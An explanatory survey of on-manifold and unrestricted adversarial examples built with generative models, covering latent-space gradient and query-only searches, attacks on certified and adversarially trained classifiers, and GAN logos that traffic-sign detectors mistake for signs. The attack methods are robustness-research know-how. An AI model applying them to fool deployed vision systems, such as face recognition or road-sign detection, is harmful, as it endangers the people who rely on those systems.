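# On-manifold adversarial examples generated from learned models of the data

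## What is an on-manifold adversarial example, and what does a generative model add?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. Most research on the subject involves making tiny changes to an existing input, such as adding faint noise to a photograph. An on-manifold adversarial example looks like real data, such as a digit a person might have written or a photograph a person might have taken. Its true label has not changed, but the model still gets it wrong. To find such failures, researchers train a generative model, a network whose outputs resemble its training data, and search those outputs for ones that the model under test misclassifies. They use the results to measure the model's reliability and train it on the failures to try to improve it.

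### Small changes and the worst case

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that people typically could not see the difference, but the classifier changed its answer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the field's interest in small changes partly to that result. They prefer to define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker makes to cause a mistake.

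The narrow definition is easy to write down, which helps explain why it is widely used. An image is a list of numbers x, and the attacker may add a second list δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε. A common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each pixel. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, no pixel may change by more than a tenth of the range. A search under such a limit is called a norm-bounded attack. These attacks are convenient because, as Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, a small enough change doesn't alter the true label, so nobody has to look at the new image to know the right answer.

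The standard defence trains the model on the worst input that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem. With U(x) for the set of inputs that the attacker may put in place of x, it reads:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ U(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, L is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the member of U(x) with the highest loss for each x. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts θ until even those inputs have a low loss. In practice, the attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. Networks that Mądry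 and colleagues trained this way kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits, and 46% on small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried.

The uncertainty set U(x) defines the inputs over which the worst case is taken. A model with almost no loss in the min-max problem is safe against everything in the set, but this gives no guarantee for inputs outside it. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball, meaning all inputs within ε of x, and called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for later work.

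The ball excludes many of the changes that matter. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also manufacture a new one in a different font or a smaller size. Drivers would still read the new sign correctly, though its image would differ greatly from the original's pixel by pixel. A new pose or a turned head changes the pixels of a person's photograph just as much. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream a boxing match illegally and crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past automatic copyright filters. Their viewers can see the change but do not mind it.

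The ball is also too wide, because it contains every pattern of noise that fits the budget, including patterns that no camera or pen produces. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives an example from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels are known to be constant. An attack that alters those pixels, however slightly, produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Robustness to such images matters if an attacker can feed pixels directly to the model, but it is much less informative about the errors the model will make on ordinary inputs.

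### The data manifold

A better uncertainty set would contain the realistic variations of x and nothing else. The usual way to think about such a set starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that high-dimensional real data lie on a smooth set of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) surveys this hypothesis. Choosing every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images are extremely sparse among possible ones. They are not scattered points, though, because small deformations of any natural image can produce others. The dimension of the manifold is roughly the number of independent ways the data vary, such as in position, lighting or stroke thickness.

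Studies of common image datasets support the manifold hypothesis. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that these studies consistently estimate the manifold's dimension to be orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. They also argue that the amount of data needed to estimate an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so the success of deep networks would be hard to explain if images really varied in as many ways as they have pixels. Taken literally, the hypothesis is probably slightly wrong, since the dimension may differ from place to place and the data may lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. For norm-bounded attacks, the hypothesis implies that the manifold takes up none of the volume of an ε-ball, because its dimension is lower than that of pixel space. Almost every direction in which an attacker can push a real image therefore leads off the manifold.

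### Three kinds of generator

Nobody can write down the manifold of face photographs, but a generator can approximate it. A generator is a learned model that turns a latent code (a short list of numbers) or random noise into a realistic input. The latent space is the set of all codes, and the generator's range is the set of all inputs it can produce.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a code z, drawn at random from a simple distribution, into an image G(z). The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real. The discriminator is trained to improve these estimates, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the discriminator to police and the generator to a counterfeiter.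 Producing a new image takes one draw of z and one pass through G. A basic GAN has no component that maps an image back to its code, so finding the code for a given photograph (inversion) requires a separate search.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained with both an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over codes, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. Training favors accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The second requirement makes it possible to generate images by drawing codes from that distribution and decoding them. Without it, a randomly drawn code would usually decode to nonsense. VAE images tend to be blurry because the encoder can assign overlapping codes to different images, and the decoder then minimizes squared error by outputting the average of those images (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles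 of Diffusion Models*).

Diffusion models replace the learned encoder with a fixed procedure that adds noise. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh noise, xᵢ = αᵢxᵢ₋₁ + βᵢε (where ε is now the noise, not a budget), until only noise remains. A network learns to undo one step at a time. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so the image emerges gradually, coarse structure first. In the basic form, the starting noise has as many entries as the image, so there is no short code to search. Such a model may also give a tiny probability to almost any image, in which case its "range" has to mean the images it produces with non-negligible probability.

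### Two definitions

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example relative to a starting point. Let x be an input with label y, let f be the classifier, and let p be the true distribution of the data. A changed version x̃ qualifies if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

In other words, the classifier is wrong while y is still the most likely label for x̃ among real data. The second condition is necessary because moving along the manifold can change what an image shows. Bending the strokes of a handwritten 5 far enough turns it into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct.

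The definition of Song and colleagues has no starting point. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and o(x) the label that people would give. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

{ x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Song and colleagues' definition of unrestricted adversarial examples lets the attacker create an image from scratch, and it includes norm-bounded examples as a subset. A photograph with invisible noise still looks realistic, so it belongs to O and can be an unrestricted adversarial example, even though the noise may have moved it off the data manifold. Song and colleagues rely on human opinion to decide which images qualify, whereas Stutz and colleagues use the true distribution. Later usage is looser. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes unrestricted attacks as changes to attributes such as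 colour, rotation or style, which suggests that they start from an existing image.

### A circle in the plane

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, illustrate the geometry with a generator small enough to draw. The code z is a single number, an "image" has just two pixels, and

g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz).

As z goes from 0 to 1, the output moves once around a circle of radius 1. The circle is the data manifold, and inputs elsewhere in the plane never occur. Changing z only moves a point along the circle, while changing the two pixels freely can move it anywhere in the plane.

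Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness in both ways. The in-distribution robustness of a point is its distance to the nearest output of g that the classifier labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest point anywhere that the classifier labels differently. The unconstrained distance is never larger than the in-distribution distance, because the whole plane includes the circle.

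An invented example shows how much on-manifold and norm-bounded adversarial examples can differ. The true class is "right" for points on the right half of the circle and "left" for the others, but the classifier labels a point "right" only when its first pixel is at least 0.2 and below 1.1. It labels (1, 0) correctly. A step of 0.1 straight outward, to (1.1, 0), changes the label, but that point is off the circle and doesn't resemble any real input. Along the circle, the label doesn't change until z passes about 0.218, at a straight-line distance of 1.26 from (1, 0). Points on the circle between there and z = 0.25 are real inputs whose true class is still "right" but which the classifier labels "left". These points and their mirror images on the lower side are the on-manifold adversarial examples. A norm-bounded attack that can move at most 0.3 from (1, 0) finds the failure off the circle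 but cannot reach any of the on-manifold ones.

The circle has one direction along it and one off it, but real images have far more directions off the manifold than along it. For handwritten characters of 28 × 28 pixels, Stutz and colleagues use codes of 10 numbers, so 10 of the 784 directions lie along the learned manifold and 774 lie off it.

### Where the generator and the data part ways

In the circle example, g is exact. Song and colleagues describe the same ideal for images, a generator whose range equals the set of legitimate images, so that searching all its codes would find every failure. Learned generators fall short of this. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which concerns attacks that reconstruct private training data, distinguishes the "data manifold" from the "generator manifold" and calls the two only "hopefully similar". *Crafting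 Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) is less careful. It perturbs the latent codes of a VAE for rows of a table and treats the decoded rows as remaining on the data manifold, which is true only to the extent that the VAE's range matches the data.

The generator's range can include inputs that are not real. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show how this can happen even when an autoencoder reconstructs every real input perfectly. The encoder may use only part of the latent space, so the decoder is never trained on the remaining codes, which can decode to points off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues saw the effect in their own results, where some of the letters their search produced were misshapen and the quality of their generator clearly limited the examples on photographs of faces.

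A generator's range can also leave out real inputs. This is especially likely when the code is short, because the outputs then form a thin set that has to pass through all the data. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* lists the low dimension of a GAN's range and inversion errors among the weaknesses of an earlier attack. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, test for such omissions in uncertainty sets learned from pairs of images, each an original and an altered version. The set built around the original should contain something within a small distance δ of the altered version, which can be checked on held-out pairs. The test detects only omissions, so a set containing every possible image would pass.

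An omission (called mode dropping when a whole kind of data is missing) is harder to notice than an unreal output, because a person can look at a misshapen letter and reject it, but a missing letter never appears among the outputs. On the circle, suppose a learned generator for the class "right" covers z only from −0.2 to 0.2 and bulges outward in the middle as far as (1.15, 0). A search of its range finds a failure at the bulge, where no real input exists. The search misses every real failure, because they all lie outside the range, where z is below −0.218 or above 0.218.

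## How is a latent space searched around a given input?

A latent search around a real input works like a norm-bounded attack, except that it changes the input's latent code instead of its pixels. The generator turns each changed code into an image, so every candidate lies in the generator's range. The classifier under test then labels the image. The search usually follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, but it can also try random changes or use only the classifier's predicted labels.

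### Following the gradient back to the code

Stutz and colleagues put the gradient search in one formula. Let x be an image with label y, z = enc(x) the code that an encoder assigns to it, dec the matching decoder and f the classifier. The search looks for the change ζ in the code that solves

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

L is the loss, as before. The latent radius η is the most by which any single number in the code may change. The computation goes as follows:

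1. The encoder turns x into z, and the search picks a starting value for ζ, often at random.
2. The decoder turns z + ζ into an image, and the classifier's output for that image gives the loss.
3. The chain rule carries the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there through the decoder to the code.
4. The search changes ζ by a small step that raises the loss.
5. If a number in ζ has moved beyond η, the search sets it back to the limit (this is the projection). It then returns to step 2, until the classifier's answer changes or the steps run out.

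The networks themselves stay fixed. Both must be differentiable, and the attacker needs access to their weights.

Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder must also fool a GAN's discriminator. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so the search can vary the image without changing its true label. They set η to 0.3 for their ten-number codes and kept every number in the code between −2 and 2. About 95% of the standard normal distribution lies in that interval, so the limit keeps the search near codes like those the decoder was trained on. They attacked 2,500 test images, running each search for up to 40 steps from each of five random starts. Some of the changes that fooled the classifier were easy to describe, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Failures of this kind were much harder to find than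 failures under a pixel attack.

With a single generator for all classes, the search can turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues tried to prevent this by reducing η to 0.1, but some of the results still changed class.

### A decoder with two numbers and three pixels

An invented example shows what happens to the gradient on its way through the decoder. Let

dec(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁).

The first and third pixels always match, so the decoder's outputs form a plane in the three-dimensional space of possible images. The classifier computes the score

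s(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5

and answers "yes" if it is positive. The starting image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the code (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.5, and its true label is "yes".

Putting the decoder into the score gives

s(dec(z)) = z₁ + z₂ − 0.5.

The weights 3 and −2 partly cancel because z₁ moves both of their pixels together. The gradient with respect to the code is (1, 1), so reducing both numbers in the code equally lowers the score fastest. With η = 0.3, the search reaches the code (0.2, 0.2) and the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), whose score is −0.1. The classifier now outputs "no". If the image's true label is still "yes", it is an on-manifold adversarial example.

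A pixel attack uses the weights 3, 1 and −2 directly. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, it lowers the first two pixels and raises the third, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and again a score of −0.1. It needed only a third of the change per pixel, but the first and third pixels no longer match, so no code produces this image. The nearest point on the plane is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), where the score is 0.4 and the answer is "yes" again. The pixel attack lowered the score by 0.6, and 0.5 of that came from leaving the plane.

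The range of a real decoder is curved, but the same calculation applies at each step to the flat surface that touches the range at the current image. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) makes this point about attacks that reconstruct private training data. Each number in the latent gradient is the rate at which the loss changes along one direction that the generator allows, and the rest of the pixel gradient is discarded. In the paper's experiments with a GAN trained on faces, the pixel gradient stayed poorly aligned with those directions throughout the search, so passing it through the generator removed most of it.

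### What a distance between codes means

Shifting a handwritten letter slightly to the left changes many pixels by a large amount, though a reader hardly notices. If one number in the code controls the letter's position, the same shift changes only that number, and only slightly, so Stutz and colleagues consider a limit on the code much more meaningful than a limit on the pixels. They could make the correspondence exact on FONTS, a synthetic dataset of letters in 1,000 typefaces, because they built its generator themselves. Its codes include the letter's position, shear, scale and rotation, so a small η allows only small movements and distortions. A learned generator doesn't guarantee this, because distances between its codes match differences in meaning only as far as training happened to arrange them that way.

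In the three-pixel example, the search result depends on how the decoder assigns codes to images. Replacing the decoder with (z₁/10, z₂, z₁/10) leaves the classifier and the plane of possible images unchanged. But the starting image now has the code (5, 0.5), and a radius of 0.3 lets the first and third pixels move by only 0.03. The search can lower the score by at most 0.33, to 0.17, so it finds no failure. Training a VAE limits this problem by giving all codes roughly the same spread, but a unit change in the code can still alter the image a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

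The search can also drift to codes that are rare in training, where the decoder's output is unreliable. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) ran gradient searches on digits, faces and scenes to find the smallest change of code that altered the classifier's answer. For an ordinarily trained classifier of male and female faces, the average change was about a tenth of the length of a typical code. On digits it was about a third, and the search ended up among codes on which the generator had no training. To counter the drift, Buzhinsky and colleagues shrank the starting code toward zero, where codes are more likely, before searching. When they shrank it by 11%, roughly half of the altered faces still had visible flaws. Shrinking it by 29% gave better images but moved the starting point away from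 the particular face and toward an average member of the class.

Other searches do not use a fixed radius. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* adds the squared length of the change to the quantity being minimized, which discourages large changes without setting a hard limit. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion and penalizes every pixel that differs from the original by more than 16/255. It uses a penalty instead of clipping because no limit on the latent code corresponds neatly to a limit on the pixels, and clipping the image and encoding it again would not preserve the code's structure.

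Shaar and colleagues made their examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The examples succeeded 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival attack. Shaar and colleagues think the examples carried over so well to other networks because the changes were smoother than those of pixel attacks. But the penalty keeps the images close to the originals, so the attack doesn't test larger changes of shape or pose.

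### Starting from a reconstruction

A latent search can only start from an image that the generator can produce. An encoder computes a code for the input in one pass. One way to invert a GAN is to minimize the squared pixel difference ‖G(z) − x‖² over all codes z. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) showed how to infer such codes for any trained GAN without a second network, as long as the generator's computations are available.

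Both methods usually give an image that only resembles x, because an imperfect generator can't reproduce real images exactly, as *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) explains. Starting from a middle layer of the generator instead of the code gives a reconstruction that is at least as close, but it also loosens the restriction, since the later layers can produce more images that don't look natural.

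The difference between x and its reconstruction is the inversion error, and it can determine whether a search finds a failure. In the three-pixel example, suppose a real image is (0.35, 0.5, 0.65), slightly off the plane. Its score is −0.25, so the classifier gets it wrong. The closest image on the plane is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a score of 0.5. The search starts from this image, which the classifier gets right, so it misses the failure on the real image.

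Buzhinsky and colleagues checked for such differences by measuring their classifiers' accuracy on reconstructions. On photographs of bedrooms and churches, all five classifiers were less accurate on reconstructions than on the originals, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. On faces, four of the five were more accurate on reconstructions, by up to one point, possibly because each class had its own generator, so each reconstruction was made using the correct label. These differences are small, but average accuracy can hide errors that cancel out.

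A code that closely reconstructs a photograph can still be a poor starting point for an attack. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) found that optimizing the code separately for each photograph could overfit, and that an attack starting from such a code could fail. They used a trained encoder instead and required the classifier to give the photograph and its reconstruction the same label.

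Poor reconstruction may also explain why some latent searches find few failures. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* tested searches on six datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit records. The VAE for that dataset recovered only 74% of the categorical entries (such as type of housing or job), compared with more than 95% on the other datasets that had them. Latent searches succeeded on at most 18.1% of the credit records, while attacks that changed the inputs directly succeeded on 87.8% to 100%. The paper attributes the low success rate to the poor reconstructions. One small dataset is limited evidence for that explanation, but a low success rate in a latent search may reflect a weak generator rather than a reliable classifier.

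### Searching by random sampling

Gradient search was not the first method. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, sampled codes at random, which let them attack systems that have no gradient or don't reveal it. They trained a GAN and a separate network, the inverter, that maps an input x to a code I(x). Their search looks for the code z̃ closest to I(x) such that

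f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

The search tries random codes within a small distance of I(x) and widens that distance until some of the resulting inputs change the classifier's answer. It then keeps the input whose code is closest to I(x). For images, each round used 5,000 samples and widened the distance by 0.01. A second version, which was about four times as fast, first finds an input that changes the answer in a wide region and then narrows the region.

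Zhao and colleagues attacked two classifiers of handwritten digits: a random forest of five decision trees, which has no gradient, and LeNet, a small neural network from the 1990s. The forest was 90.45% accurate and LeNet 98.71%. The average distance to a failure was 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet. With the slower version of the search, reaching a distance of 1.24 in steps of 0.01 takes 124 rounds, or 620,000 images. The gradient search of Stutz and colleagues takes at most about 200 steps per image, although they attacked different classifiers and had a different aim. Random changes are inefficient because few of them point toward a mistake. Buzhinsky and colleagues saw this with one face whose reconstruction a classifier already got wrong. When they added moderate random noise to its code, the classifier was right 82.5% of the time.

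Random sampling also worked on text, where small changes to the input are hard to define. Zhao and colleagues used it to fool three classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also looked for mistakes in the October 2017 version of Google Translate by searching for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. For example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

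Zhao and colleagues' formula requires the classifier's answer to change but doesn't require the true label to stay the same. They assumed that nearby codes keep their label and acknowledged that distant ones sometimes do not. This complicates their finding that more accurate classifiers have failures farther from the input, since some of the distant digits may have become different digits.

### Searching with only the final answer

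Many commercial services return only their top answer for an image. Na and colleagues built Latent-HSJA for this situation, a latent search based on an earlier pixel attack called HopSkipJump. The attacker wants a picture that resembles person A but that the classifier identifies as person B. The search encodes a photograph of each and starts from B's code, whose image the classifier already labels as B. It then moves toward A's code, using the classifier's answers to stay on B's side of the boundary. The classifier labels every accepted image as B, so the attack always succeeds by that measure, but the final pictures vary in how much they look like A.

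Na and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of 307 celebrities with an accuracy of 87.82%, using the face generator StyleGAN2. They measured the resemblance to A with a similarity score for faces, for which higher is better:

| Queries to the classifier | Latent-HSJA | HopSkipJump on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

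The latent search did better than the pixel attack with few queries because it changes broad features of the face first, while the pixel attack starts with a visibly disrupted picture. The pixel attack overtook it with more queries. The comparison favours the latent search because Na and colleagues compared its pictures with the reconstruction of A instead of the real photograph, which leaves out the inversion error. They also noted that a small distance between codes sometimes still gave an unsuitable picture.

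Na and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Clarifai's celebrity recognition, with the company's permission. The service could recognize more than 10,000 faces and charged $0.001 per query, so an attack with about 20,000 queries cost around $20. Over five random pairs of celebrities, the average similarity was 0.694, lower than the 0.719 the attack reached after 1,000 queries against their own classifier.

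## Can images made from scratch fool classifiers that resist small perturbations?

A search that starts from a real image can use that image's label, but it covers only images near it. Song and colleagues searched without a starting image. They set a generator to produce a chosen class, such as the digit 3, and searched its codes for an image of that class that the classifier would label as something else. They attacked classifiers with the strongest defences of 2018 against small perturbations. The classifiers mislabelled all of the resulting images, though people gave most of them the intended label.

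### The search

Because the attack doesn't start from a real image, it needs a generator that can produce images of a chosen class. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator g(z, y) takes a label y along with the code z. Besides the generator and discriminator, an AC-GAN has an auxiliary classifier c, which is trained to predict the labels of both real and generated images. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as real and when c classifies them as class y.

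The search draws a random starting code z⁰ and follows the gradient to a code z that minimizes

L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − η, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)).

L₀ falls as the target classifier f becomes more confident in the wrong label t. A variant accepts any wrong label.

L₁ keeps the search near its starting point by penalizing any movement beyond η in each of the m numbers in the code. Different starting codes therefore lead to different failures, whereas without L₁ the search might end at the same image every time.

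L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident that the image still shows y. Here c stands in for a human observer, in the hope that c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues set the weight of L₂ to 100 for house numbers and faces but to zero in every experiment on handwritten digits, where only the generator's training and the penalty for moving away from the starting code kept the image in its class.

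If the search ends without fooling the classifier, it starts again from a new random code.

A second version adds a little noise to the generated image to reach realistic images that the generator can't produce on its own. The search adjusts the code and the noise together, with the noise limited to 0.3 per pixel for handwritten digits and 0.03 for the other images. Ordinary norm-bounded attacks are the special case in which the "generator" looks up real images by number and the code is fixed, so the search adjusts only the noise.

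### Human votes and certified defences

Song and colleagues paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the images. Five workers saw each image and chose a label or "N/A", and the majority decided. In a trial on real handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

The first targets were two classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. A certificate is a proof that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. For ε = 0.1, the certificates showed that such changes could succeed on at most 35.0% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit against each classifier. By the workers' votes, 86.6% of the images succeeded against the first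 classifier and 88.8% against the second.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't contradict the certificates. The certificates cover only small changes to existing images, and a newly generated digit can differ from those images by much more.

The two kinds of percentage also have different denominators. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of real images that any small perturbation could make the classifier get wrong. The search, by contrast, keeps only images that fool the classifier, and workers gave the intended label to 88.8% of those. That figure doesn't measure how many starting codes the search had to try, or how often the classifier would fail on ordinary digits.

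The rate also varied by digit. Only 48.3% of the images meant to be a 1 succeeded against the first classifier and 57.3% against the second, while every other digit reached at least 80%. This may be because a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it without turning it into another digit or a scribble.

A norm-bounded attack can also defeat these classifiers if its budget is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the budget to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed workers pairs of images, one real and one adversarial, and asked which was artificial. Workers picked out the perturbed images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits looked more natural than the perturbed ones but were still fairly easy to spot.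 The test doesn't separate the effect of the search from the generator's ordinary flaws, because it included no digits generated without a search.

### Adversarially trained networks

Song and colleagues next attacked networks trained on norm-bounded adversarial examples. This time each image had to produce a particular wrong answer, and they made 100 images for each pair of true and wrong labels. They used handwritten digits, house numbers from Google Street View and celebrity photographs that the classifier sorted into male and female. All figures are percentages:

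| Network attacked | Accuracy on real images | Success of norm-bounded attack | Success of generated images | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Mądry and colleagues' network) | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| House numbers | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Faces | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The networks for handwritten digits and faces resisted small perturbations, so their failures on generated images support the claim that this resistance doesn't extend to new images. The house-number network is weaker evidence, because a norm-bounded attack already fooled it 59.9% of the time.

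Song and colleagues trained the generator on all available images, including the test sets and 531,131 extra house numbers, because they assumed that an attacker could collect many images. They trained the classifiers only on the training sets. The generator may therefore have learned to produce images like the test images that a classifier already got wrong. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassifies 1.6% of the MNIST test digits, or about 160 images, and a search for failures would tend to find codes that produce images similar to these. Such images would still be real failures, but ordinary testing would have found them too.

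Song and colleagues then gave other classifiers the digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and that workers had confirmed. The network they were made for got all of them wrong. The others had these accuracies, in percent:

| Classifier | Real digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
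| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues (certified) | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong (certified) | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Without noise, an undefended network of the same design classified 95.1% of the digits correctly, so most of the digits were not hard to classify and most of the failures were specific to the network under attack. The two certified classifiers made more mistakes on these digits than the undefended networks did. Adding noise made the attack transfer better in four of the five cases, but part of that gain may be unrelated to the generator. The noise, at 0.3 per pixel, is three times as large as the changes the certificates cover, and the undefended networks have no protection against noise.

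### Why small changes to the code add up

Song and colleagues explain the failures with an argument that researchers had already used for pixel attacks. Suppose that a classifier's score is roughly linear in the code:

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w · z + b.

If every entry in the code moves by η in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by η times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of entries m, so many small changes can add up to a large one. For example, with 100 entries, weights of size 0.5 and η = 0.1, the score rises by 5. Moving each entry up or down by 0.1 at random would typically change the score by only about 0.5, because most of the changes would cancel.

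The argument assumes an ideal generator, whose images always show the requested class. Without that assumption, the same sum could just as easily change what the image shows. Song and colleagues offer a second argument for imperfect generators, based on random linear maps with m inputs, n outputs and independent weights no larger than K. If each input moves by at most η, then with probability 1 − p the average change per output is at most

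4ηK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/p)) / n) + ηKm.

The bound is small for a map with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator, which turns a short code into many pixels. A classifier instead turns many pixels into a few scores. So when the two disagree about a label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

Song and colleagues call the assumptions behind this argument strong, and they did not prove the argument for nonlinear networks. A trained network's weights are not independent random numbers. A small average change per pixel can also change the label, since closing the two gaps in a 3 changes few pixels but turns it into an 8. The workers' votes are better evidence that the images kept their intended labels, though the five workers did not all agree on roughly half of the images.

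### Training the generator to produce failures

Each of Song and colleagues' images requires its own search. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, moved that work into the training of the generator, so that almost any random code would produce a failure. They first trained a class-conditional GAN on real images and made a copy of its generator. They then adjusted the copy to minimize

αLₐ + βL_d,

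where Lₐ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label, and L_d is the pixel distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code and class, with a little random noise added to the original. L_d is there to keep the images realistic.

Once trained, the copy made 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes. The 0.2 seconds doesn't include training time, and a copy trained against one classifier may be of little use against another.

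Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN and Song and colleagues' attack on networks trained on norm-bounded adversarial examples from repeated gradient steps. On four such networks for handwritten digits, AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time and Song and colleagues' attack 44.5% to 87.8%. On three for faces, the ranges were 97.8% to 99.6% and 81.6% to 90.6%. But AT-GAN's images transferred less well between networks. When Wang and colleagues generated faces against an undefended network and tested them on an adversarially trained one, AT-GAN succeeded 17.6% of the time and the older attack 38.8%.

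AT-GAN's success rates measure how often the classifier's answer differs from the requested class. Wang and colleagues report no human labelling, so a requested 3 that came out as an 8 would count as a success if the classifier called it an 8. The distance term discourages such changes, but it measures differences in pixels rather than meaning. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the original generator is perfect, the distribution of the copy's images approaches that of real data as the distance shrinks to zero. In that limit, the two generators produce the same images, and the copy could fool only a classifier that fails on tiny changes.

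### Logos that a detector takes for traffic signs

A generator can also produce objects that a model detects but should ignore. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) attacked detectors that locate traffic signs in street scenes. They pasted company logos from an existing GAN into a street photograph and searched for input codes whose logos the detector reported as signs. An attacker could put such a logo on a car or a billboard without attracting much attention.

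The search needs no class label, but it does need to keep the logos natural. Kotuliak and colleagues compared the mean μ and variance σ² of the numbers in the code with those of the standard normal distribution used in training, and penalized the difference:

log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Without it, the search moved to codes that the GAN had almost never received in training, and the logos looked worse. The search also varied each logo's position, size, brightness and sharpness at random so that the result would work under different conditions.

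Within 2,000 steps, the search fooled two accurate detectors, both versions of Faster R-CNN, in 67% and 76% of attempts. It fooled SSD Mobilenet, a faster detector, in only 5% of attempts. That low rate is not good evidence of reliability, because SSD Mobilenet was also much worse at finding real signs. Between 17% and 64% of the logos made for one detector also fooled another.

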